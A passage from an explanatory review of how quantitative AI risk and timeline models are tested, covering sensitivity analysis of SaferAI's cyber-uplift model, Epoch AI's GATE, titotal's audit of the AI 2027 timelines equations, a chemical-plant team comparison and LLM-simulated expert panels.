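It is a little surprising that the four factors look equally uncertain. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expected refining quantities, such as the number of actors, to be more useful at first than refining probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 1. The human experts did disagree far more about quantities. But a language model supplied the estimates for most scenarios, and its answers tended to vary less than the humans' did, which may partly explain the result.

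The Shapley results show no consistent driver of uplift either. A factor that explained most of the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in the next, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. The simulated experts' reasons were that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. These reasons are plausible, but a language model generated them, so a review should test them before anyone treats the volume of attacks as a smaller concern.

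Murray and colleagues also broke down the increase in the chance of success by tactic. Five of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue had more influence than the rest: gaining initial access, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, and causing the final damage. With the AI of late 2025, initial access was among the most important tactics in many scenarios, but its chance of success fell in others.

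### When narrower ranges look like lower risk

Two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a highly capable state and ransomware against large companies, had a lower estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. One explanation is that AI hinders skilled attackers. The simulated experts wrote that the tools available then could mislead their users and slow them down.

The other explanation is an artefact of the ranges. Baseline estimates often had a long upper tail. The language model was given those ranges but often produced narrower, more symmetric ones. In the fraud example, the baseline for harm per success has a low of $0.2 million, a best guess of $0.5 million and a high of $2 million, so the PERT mean is (0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 2) / 6 = $0.7 million. Suppose the model simulates an expert who thinks AI makes each fraud slightly worse, and produces estimates of $0.4 million, $0.55 million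 and $0.7 million. The best guess rises by 10 percent, but the mean falls by 21 percent to $0.55 million, only because the upper tail is much shorter.

Murray and colleagues think both explanations apply. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell. Individual factors also fell in the scenarios on data theft, the sale of stolen passwords and flooding websites with traffic, but the total still rose in those scenarios because other factors more than offset the fall. The attribution revealed a problem there that a reader who saw only the totals would have had no reason to suspect.

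The analyst could separate the two explanations by keeping the shape of the baseline range and scaling it by the change in the best guess. In the harm example, this would give a mean of $0.77 million, and the apparent benefit of AI would disappear. If the estimate for espionage still fell after this correction, the case that AI hinders skilled spies would be much stronger.

### Models that readers can adjust

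Some modelers publish a version that readers can change. The research organisation Epoch AI did this with an economic model of automation, described in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and research, which allow AI to take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment. The model predicts growth and automation and doesn't estimate the chance of harm, but many arguments about AI risk depend on how fast such a loop would run.

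The speed of automation depends mainly on the "FLOP gap", which is roughly how much more computing power it takes to automate all tasks than to automate the first ones. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) If the gap is small, AI takes over a large share of work soon after it crosses a threshold.

Growth also depends heavily on a substitution parameter, which sets how much the tasks AI can't do limit total output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses a default of −0.65, at which yearly growth may exceed 20 percent once AI automates 30 percent of tasks. A standard economic formula gives an idea of how much this choice matters. If AI did 30 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, the combined output of all tasks would rise by 73 percent at −0.65 but only 20 percent at −2.

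A playground of this kind makes it easy to test inputs one at a time, but it can also encourage the opposite mistake of setting every input to an extreme at once. GATE's users can load ready-made sets of inputs, such as the 5th or 95th percentile value of every parameter. Together, these values are far more extreme than the percentile suggests. If the four fraud inputs were independent, the chance of all four exceeding their 95th percentiles would be 1 in 160,000.

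Epoch AI also warns that the software can fail to find the right solution for some settings, and advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the answer jumps. It describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that are more reliable for general patterns than for exact figures. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says the team was still investigating how robust the findings were when it released the model.

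Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes an earlier model with a public playground, which Epoch AI's staff helped build. The model's main result is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Coefficient Giving, the funder that hosts the report, uses a Monte Carlo simulation to plot this interval against the year of full automation.

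The FLOP gap is probably the most important input here as well. In a simplified version of the model, if usable computing power grows tenfold a year, a gap of 10,000 times takes four years to cross and a gap of a million times takes six. In the full model, AI also speeds up its own development. If the computing power needed for full automation stays fixed, a smaller gap makes the final transition faster but delays its end, because earlier AI systems have helped less with research. A single ranking of inputs would hide this effect, and the same change looks alarming or reassuring depending on which result the analyst reports.

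In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stayed the same. An input could therefore have a large effect on what AI can do but a small effect on GDP, so Davidson reports measures of both.

### Judgments that the test takes for granted

All these methods accept the ranges they are given. In the fraud example, harm came first because the analyst put its upper limit at $2 million. Here is what happens to the first-order shares under two other choices that an analyst could defend:

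| Input | Original PERT ranges | Harm narrowed to $0.3–1 million | Original ranges, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per success | 50% | 24% | 37% |
| Chance of success | 21% | 35% | 24% |
| Criminal groups | 17% | 30% | 20% |
| Attempts per group | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Combinations | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| Mean loss | $32 million | $25 million | $66 million |

Narrowing one range moves harm from first to third in the ranking, although nobody has learned anything about fraud. An overconfident expert can make an input look unimportant in the same way. Saltelli and colleagues also describe modelers who deliberately shrink the ranges because an honest analysis would give a uselessly wide result. They argue that reviewers should check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges. Reviewers can only do this if the modelers publish where each limit came from.

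A sensitivity analysis attributes none of the uncertainty in a risk model's output to anything the model treats as certain. SaferAI's simulations take the AI model's test score as known. The finding that four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty therefore leaves out testing errors, which Murray and colleagues worry about most, and attack routes that the risk model doesn't list.

Jackson and colleagues recommend two partial tests of a risk model's quality when there are no outcomes to compare it with. The first is sensitivity analysis. If a large change in a parameter barely changes the result, an error in that parameter may not matter much. The second is to check whether Shapley rankings stay stable when the experts' answers change. If they do, the model is at least internally consistent. Neither finding shows that the model describes the world correctly.

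Sensitivity analysis also takes the model's equations for granted. *GATE* acknowledges that varying the inputs can't fully address limits in how the model represents AI development and labour markets. Its reviewers concentrated on those limits. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, objected that the model's assumptions amounted to ignoring the possibility that AI becomes much faster or better than humans. Changing the value of the FLOP gap would not resolve that objection. The economist Ben Golub, in *GATE review*, found some of the cost assumptions controversial but valued the explicit equations as a starting point for argument.

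The fraud example has the same limitation. If general security quality decides all three steps of an attack, as in the earlier version, the chance of success is 0.25. This is above the range of 0.02 to 0.10, so a million simulation runs would never produce it. To find an error like this, someone has to change the equations, as critics of the AI 2027 timelines model did.

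## How critics tested the equations of the AI 2027 timelines model

The date when AI reaches a capability determines which years of harm a risk model should count. In the invented fraud example, AI raised the expected loss from $20 million to $60 million a year. If criminals get that AI in January 2028, it adds $200 million in expected losses by the end of 2032. A delay until January 2033 would remove that added loss from the period and give companies five more years to improve their defences.

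AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario, supported the date with a simulation, and released the code. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the equations and found that one of the main growth curves would reach infinity in under four years, whatever its starting point.

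### How the original timelines model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

The simpler of the timelines model's two methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. It uses figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In early 2025, the best AI model had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at 80 percent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 working years on tests like METR's, partly because real projects are messier than test tasks. Nikola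 Jurkovic thought 1.5 working months would be enough.

A working year is 2,000 hours, so Lifland's threshold is 80,000 times the starting value, or 16.3 doublings. The two forecasters estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. If that rate stays constant, growth is exponential and 16.3 doublings take 73 months. Jurkovic's threshold is just under ten doublings away, so reaching it takes 45 months.

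Growth that is faster than exponential is called superexponential. Lifland and Jurkovic represented it by making each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This gives 37 months for Lifland's threshold and 29 months for Jurkovic's. Lifland put a 45 percent chance on exponential growth, 45 percent on superexponential growth and 10 percent on a slowdown, while Jurkovic put 50, 40 and 10 percent on the same outcomes.

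The simulation also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. In Lifland's central estimate, research on better algorithms speeds up gradually, until it goes 8.5 times as fast when a superhuman coder arrives. This speedup applies to every growth curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grows faster than exponentially. After smaller adjustments, such as adding a few months for making the AI cheap and fast, Lifland's median date was August 2027.

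Lifland preferred the more detailed method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and estimates when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve. The time-horizon equations then model the progress from there to month-long projects. Six more gaps follow, such as handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests of whether the code is right. The forecasters guessed how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

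Lifland's central guesses for the time-horizon step and the six gaps add up to 42.5 months. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who contributed to the write-up, made guesses that add up to 74.6 months. More than a third of the difference comes from working without ready-made tests, which FutureSearch expected to take 18.3 months and Lifland 6. This method produced a median of December 2028 from Lifland's guesses and 2032 from FutureSearch's.

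### titotal's audit

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined only the timelines forecast and left the rest of AI 2027 alone. The write-up described its growth curves in words and contained almost no equations, so titotal worked them out from the text and about 300 lines of code. They plotted the curves using the forecasters' central estimates, compared them with METR's 11 data points, ran the research speedup backwards in time, and fitted some rival curves. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors. The use of central estimates makes the equations easier to follow, but it can't reproduce the simulation's full range of dates, as titotal acknowledges.

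The trouble with the superexponential formula is that 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) never exceeds 45, however large n is. An AI that follows this curve from spring 2025 has an infinite time horizon by about the start of 2029. When titotal asked for the horizon in 2030, the formula returned a complex number. In general, the curve reaches infinity after the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shrinks. The forecasters had set this fraction at 10 percent with no range around it, although it matters a great deal:

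| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

The starting value hardly affects the superexponential curve. If METR had measured a horizon of 7.5 minutes instead of 15, AI would need one more doubling, which would delay the exponential curve by 4.5 months but the superexponential one by less than a month. An extreme case makes the problem obvious. If AI could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 36 more doublings. The exponential curve would reach Lifland's threshold 13 years later, but the superexponential curve would reach it only eight months later.

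A Reddit user had already tried a nanosecond starting horizon in the actual simulation. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because the other curves depend on the start. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting value should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, since the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. His objection is fair for the nanosecond test but doesn't apply to the 7.5-minute case, where the date depends almost entirely on two judgments, the initial doubling time and the 10 percent by which each later doubling shortens. Changing the doubling time from 2.5 to 9 months, the two ends of the forecasters' range, delays the 10-year horizon from 21 months away to 74.

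### The fit to past data

The critic titotal tested the model's research speedup formula by applying it to past years. The formula implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same document, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster.

The cause was a bug. A speed of 1 means humans working without AI help, so only the part above 1 should grow. With a speed of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the intended speed halfway through was

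1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87.

The code instead multiplied the whole speed, which gave 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06. This overstated how much AI would help in the middle years. When projected backwards, the same formula gave speeds below 1, which would mean that human researchers once worked more slowly than they would with no AI.

With the speedups included, the central superexponential curve also missed METR's historical data, and the exponential one fitted only loosely. The AI 2027 website showed a curve that appeared to fit much better. According to titotal, Lifland confirmed that the timelines model had not produced this curve and that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. In its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the code used 10 percent. The graph also left out METR's two earliest AI models, and including them would have made the fit look worse. Kokotajlo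 and the writer Scott Alexander, another contributor to AI 2027, had shared versions of this graph with new test results added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. Lifland then plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve didn't represent them.

titotal found that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation did not use one of the method's own calculations. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026. The code instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen, and Lifland's ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the omission a falsehood, then apologised after finding the chosen dates in a table. Fitting the curve also required guessing the highest possible score. The forecasters tried values around 2.0 and reported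 that the choice made little difference, but with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. They had some basis for a higher ceiling, since estimates from RE-Bench's creators average 1.67.

### Other curves that fit

Without the research speedups, the superexponential formula fits METR's data well and gives an infinite time horizon by 2030. titotal fitted another curve, also with three adjustable numbers, whose growth rate rises steadily. It fits equally well but gives a horizon of a few months in 2030, so METR's 11 data points can't be used to choose between the curves. METR had decided not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

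titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them:

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The growth rate rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
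| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

Some of these stories require ignoring part of the data. The top one, for example, leaves out the earliest AI models as too weak to count. Even so, the table shows that the choice of threshold matters little on the fastest curves and much more on the slower ones. On METR's exponential, Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds give results four years apart.

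### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges several errors but rejects the verdict that the timelines model was bad. The group had offered a bounty for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, whose comments had prompted an earlier revision. Fixing the speedup bug delayed the median by about nine months. With Johnson's suggestions and a few small fixes by the group, Lifland's time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

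The group also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth. Companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished AI model. The shrinking delay is evidence against acceleration, because it makes release dates fall closer together than completion dates, but the original write-up had counted it as evidence for acceleration. If a company released one model seven months after finishing it and the next only one month after, the two models were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest.

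The AI Futures Project replied that the bug caused the poor fit to past data. Fixing it makes the superexponential curve fit much better and the exponential curve fit worse. The AI Futures Project admits that this was luck, because nobody had run the simulation backwards before publication. It also warns against relying too much on such tests, since METR's trend combines three different benchmarks and is noisy.

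The group now thinks 45 percent was too low a chance for superexponential growth. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. In its reply, the group adds that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and self-correction, so an AI that has learned these skills should improve quickly.

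titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense. METR counts how often an AI succeeds, and as the original write-up conceded, people also fail more often on longer tasks. If the same is true of AI, its 80 percent horizon stays finite even when it beats every human. The AI Futures Project answers that a horizon measures how long humans take over a task, so an AI that can do everything humans can, reliably enough, has no limit. Even if this is right, it only means that the curve must bend upwards at some point. It is weak support for a bend that starts in 2025, or for 10 percent instead of 5.

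### Whether to publish an imperfect forecast

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a toy model that looked like rigorous research. They advised plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer a forecast of their own.

The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid making assumptions about AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is guessing how long lawyers' careers will last, even without putting a number on it. The alternative to a flawed timelines model is intuition alone, which the group thinks is worse. It adds that publishing a model shows readers where a date came from and lets others improve on it. As a precedent, it cites Tom Davidson's takeoff model, in which correcting some key inputs moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

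Outside opinion was divided. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised titotal for doing the mathematics, sharing code and consulting the forecasters first. Other readers defended acting on the forecast because, they argued, most people were doing nothing to prepare for fast AI progress and a career change was a reasonable hedge. The contributors themselves had disagreed from the start. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained why FutureSearch's overall median was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

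The defence of publishing is convincing, but it doesn't justify the graph, because readers can't learn where a date came from if the curve they see isn't the one in the code. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer saying the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

### How the medians moved

Lifland revised the timelines model in May 2025, and the new version appeared on the website in June, after titotal had written most of the audit. The largest change was to an equation, in which each doubling of total research effort now produces the same amount of progress, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. This change alone moved the time-horizon median 13 months later. Adding a range around the 10 percent moved the median by one month, but a range centred on the same value mostly widens the spread of results. titotal welcomed the range but objected that the new equations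 were more complicated, largely unexplained and still not compared with past data.

At the end of 2025 the group replaced the entire timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts an "automated coder", a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward by more than a year, and AI Productivity (2026), a news site, reported a similar shift for Lifland. One reason was a newer version of METR's tests.

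| Date | Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, time horizons | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, benchmarks and gaps | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, time horizons, revised | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, benchmarks and gaps, revised | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland, time horizons, bug also fixed | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
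| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, overall view | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland, overall view | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo, overall view | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Lifland, overall view | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |

Overall views include factors that the simulations leave out, so the rows aren't all comparable. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either simulation's. He chose a later date because he expected the timelines model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, and this adjustment turned out to be justified.

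### Three ways to the same date

In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and made them less dependent on time horizons. The update calls the weaknesses of the time-horizon method huge, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It adds two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at those companies).

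In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the speedup multiple minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

The present speedup is hard to measure, however. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a speedup of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027.

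Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and uplift, and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and all three use the same projection of how fast AI capabilities will grow. An error in that projection would move every date in the same direction. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the simple uplift results before settling his uplift inputs. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if someone else chose the inputs for one method, or if the forecasters registered them beforehand.

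### The forecasts so far

AI 2027 predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the scenario's main date hasn't yet passed. The original time-horizon method gave 2026 as the single most likely year, which looks too early because in August 2026 the group still expected even the easier milestone to be in the future. titotal's two fastest curves reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, which was also too early if that threshold was right.

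In its August update, the group scored the world as moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group thinks the scenario accurately described coding automation in early 2026, but the scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened. The group is scoring its own forecast, which could bias the result, and the score depends on which measures it includes.

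The evidence so far can't settle the argument about equations, because a slow start on a superexponential curve and a fast stretch on an exponential one look much alike for a year or two. The long-run exponential that METR favoured would have put a superhuman coder in 2031 or later, which remains possible.

### What earlier reviewers missed

Hundreds of people commented on AI 2027 before publication, but Lifland later said that almost none of them looked at the timelines write-up, which had received perhaps 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. The FutureSearch forecasters did look at it, but Lifland had mainly asked them to estimate the model's inputs. None of the reviewers raised titotal's objections.

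This mistake is easy to repeat. A reviewer who estimates doubling times and gap sizes can disagree strongly with the original forecasters, as FutureSearch did, without noticing that the curve goes to infinity. titotal could notice it because the code was public and short. Lifland also answered questions, ran new simulations on request and corrected the write-up.

### Comparing structures in a risk model

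titotal's tests would work on most risk models. A reviewer can write out the equations from the code, since the prose may describe something else, and enter absurd starting values to see whether the answer responds. Running the equations over past years shows whether they imply a history that never happened. Then the reviewer swaps in another equation that fits the same data and checks whether the conclusion survives.

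Jackson and colleagues recommend maintaining several risk models with different structures and learning from where they differ. Swapping one equation is a small version of this. Similar results across the models should raise confidence. Even models that give different estimates of the size of a loss can rank the possible defences in the same order, and a decision may require only that ranking.

The fraud example had two structures with identical inputs. In one, the three steps succeed or fail independently, and in the other, the general quality of a company's security decides all of them. Suppose a regulator can halve the chance of either the first step, getting into the network, or the last, moving the money out:

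| | Steps independent | Security quality decides every step |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | $20 million | $100 million |
| Halve the chance of getting in | $10 million | $100 million |
| Halve the chance of moving the money | $10 million | $50 million |

In the right-hand column, keeping criminals out of more companies achieves nothing, because the worst-defended quarter still fail at every step. Stopping transfers halves the loss under both structures, so the regulator can choose that defence without knowing which structure is right. If stopping transfers cost three times as much, the regulator would first need to find out whether the same companies tend to fail at every step.

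Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging several risk models, as weather forecasters do, with more weight on those that have predicted well. Weather forecasters can do this because they can check their predictions every day. The two curves that titotal fitted to METR's data match it equally well, so they would get equal weight, and the average would depend mainly on which curves someone had thought to include. Until AI risk models can also be checked against outcomes, modelers would do better to present their results side by side.

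## Independent estimates of the same risk

In independent re-estimation, a second group estimates the same risk, or fills in the same model structure, without relying on the first group's numbers. The errors it can find depend on what it is free to change. FutureSearch's forecasters, for example, changed the inputs of the AI 2027 timelines model and got a later date, but they kept its equations, so their estimate could not reveal the model's faulty curve.

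Suppose a team estimates the expected loss in the invented fraud example at $20 million a year. A reviewer could give new experts the same formula and ask them only for the input values, as several people have done with Carlsmith's six probabilities for power-seeking AI. If the new experts get $60 million, the difference comes from the values they chose or from how they read the questions, because everything else is the same.

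The reviewer could instead give a new team only the question and let it choose its own scenarios, steps, data and experts. The gap between the two estimates then shows how much the result depends on who does the work. Any of those choices could cause the gap, so the teams have to compare them to find the cause.

Reviewers can also ask the original experts to estimate the yearly loss directly, so that both estimates draw on the same knowledge. If the experts' separate answers multiply to $20 million but they put the total at $60 million, they may have in mind a factor the formula leaves out, such as the same companies failing at every step. They may also just be bad at estimating totals.

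### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

The best evidence on teams that build their own risk models comes from the chemical industry. Around 1990 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, had separate teams assess the same chemical plant, and their results varied widely. From 1998 to 2001 the Centre ran a follow-up, ASSURANCE, with Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to find out why such differences arise.

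*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares seven teams' assessments of a plant that stored up to 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia. The teams included Britain's safety regulator, a consultancy and several research institutes. They worked from the same documents, made one site visit and shared the answers to their questions. Each team used its own methods, but all seven covered a common list of accidents. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each one.

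For some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The coordinators then fixed several assumptions for everyone, and the six teams calculated again:

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest, shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe at a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
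| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it ran all year. Those two differences alone could change the answer by a factor of 39,000. Once every team assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, the disagreement nearly vanished.

The teams had a real disagreement about the truck arm. One team split the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving at the wrong moment, a defective flange and a badly connected one. It could find failure statistics only for the mechanical break, so it guessed the figures for the other three, and its estimate depended far more on those guesses than on the statistic. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest.

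Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the shared assumptions mostly narrowed the range to a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck arm as the exception. Their table also shows a second exception, the bursting truck tank, for which the spread grew because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold in the recalculation.

Other differences came from the data. Teams used different handbooks of failure rates, and some took different numbers from the same handbook because they disagreed about which entry fitted the plant. Estimates of harm also varied. For a spill from a ship's tank onto water, the estimated distance at which the gas would still kill 1 percent of people ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres, mainly because the teams expected anywhere from 8 to 60 percent of the ammonia to evaporate. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank vanished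 and released everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole in part of the roof.

The teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six that calculated frequencies ranked the bursting truck tank as the least likely, and they largely agreed on which accidents were most likely. The seventh team ranked the tank burst among the most likely because it counted how many things had to go wrong, only one or two, without considering how rare each one was.

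Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the spread between the teams' estimates was much wider than each team's own error range. A reader with only one team's report could not have told from it how much another competent team's estimate might differ.

### SaferAI's human and simulated panels

SaferAI used the same risk model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies with two groups: nine human experts and five fictional experts, the latter all played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both groups estimated six probabilities, the number of gangs, the number of attempts per gang, and two kinds of damage.

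Murray and colleagues found that the simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 percent. The human panel's estimate of total uplift was in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate.

Multiplication explains how gaps that look tolerable one at a time become so large. Suppose the simulated panel puts each of the six probabilities 6 percent lower, and halves the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack. Then its total is

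0.94⁶ × 0.5³ = 0.69 × 0.125 = 0.086

of the human total, or nearly 12 times lower. Most of that comes from the three quantities. If some of the gaps ran the other way they would partly cancel, but nobody should count on it.

The humans also disagreed with one another, mainly about quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The discussion between the two rounds showed the assumptions behind their guesses. Some experts thought a lack of technical skill was keeping people out of ransomware, in which case AI would bring in many more. Others thought the real barriers were money and reputation, which AI doesn't supply. They also disagreed about whether gangs would want to attack more often and risk attracting attention, and whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

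Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some outliers were as confident as the other experts. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

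With only nine experts, such oddities can change the average a lot. If eight experts imply a loss of $100 million and the ninth implies $1 billion, the mean is $200 million. A different panel of nine could easily have produced a different headline estimate. An earlier pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), put one question about AI-assisted malware to two human panels. Their average answers were 16.6 percentage points apart, according to a later comparison in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

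This makes the 6 percent agreement harder to interpret. Lorenz and Fritz put the pilot's question to five personas played by GPT-5.1, and the result was 5 points from that of one human panel, much closer than the human panels were to each other. An AI panel can therefore match one group of experts and still be far from another.

### Why five personas are not five experts

Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. General forecasters might stand in for some of them, although participants doubted that this would work for very technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap and always available, but SaferAI's five were trained on the same data, so they presumably made many of the same mistakes.

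Suppose each persona's estimate has a typical error of 20 percent that it shares with the other personas, and a separate error of 10 percent that it doesn't share. One persona's typical error is then √(0.20² + 0.10²), or 22.4 percent. Averaging five personas reduces only the separate part, so the typical error is √(0.20² + 0.10²/5), or 20.5 percent. That is about as accurate as averaging 1.2 independent experts who each have a typical error of 22.4 percent. Averaging a thousand personas would still leave a typical error of about 20 percent.

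Lorenz and Fritz re-estimated SaferAI's ransomware scenario with panels of personas run on two other AI models. In the first round, different personas on the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different AI models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of their panel's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between AI models fell only to 4.4. The second round made each panel look more certain without bringing the two panels much closer together.

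The counts showed the largest differences. These are the median final answers for an AI that can solve even the hardest test task:

| | Baseline | Nine humans | Personas on GPT-5.1 | Personas on Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Gangs × attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two AI models' values in the last row differ by a factor of 19, before anyone has estimated damage. SaferAI had found its simulated panel more cautious than the humans and warned that its totals might be too low. With Opus 4.1, they would apparently have been too high. Anyone correcting for the bias of simulated experts has to measure it again for each AI model.

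The re-estimate also revealed a badly worded question. SaferAI wrote in its worksheet that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average, then asked for the average ransom. The humans started from $550,000, while four of the five personas in each AI panel started from 30 percent of that, $165,000. Read literally, the question covered all successful attacks, so the personas were arguably right, but Lorenz and Fritz treat the larger figure as the intended one. When they reworded the question, every persona started within 6 percent of $550,000. Using the wrong figure would change the ransom by a factor of 3.3.

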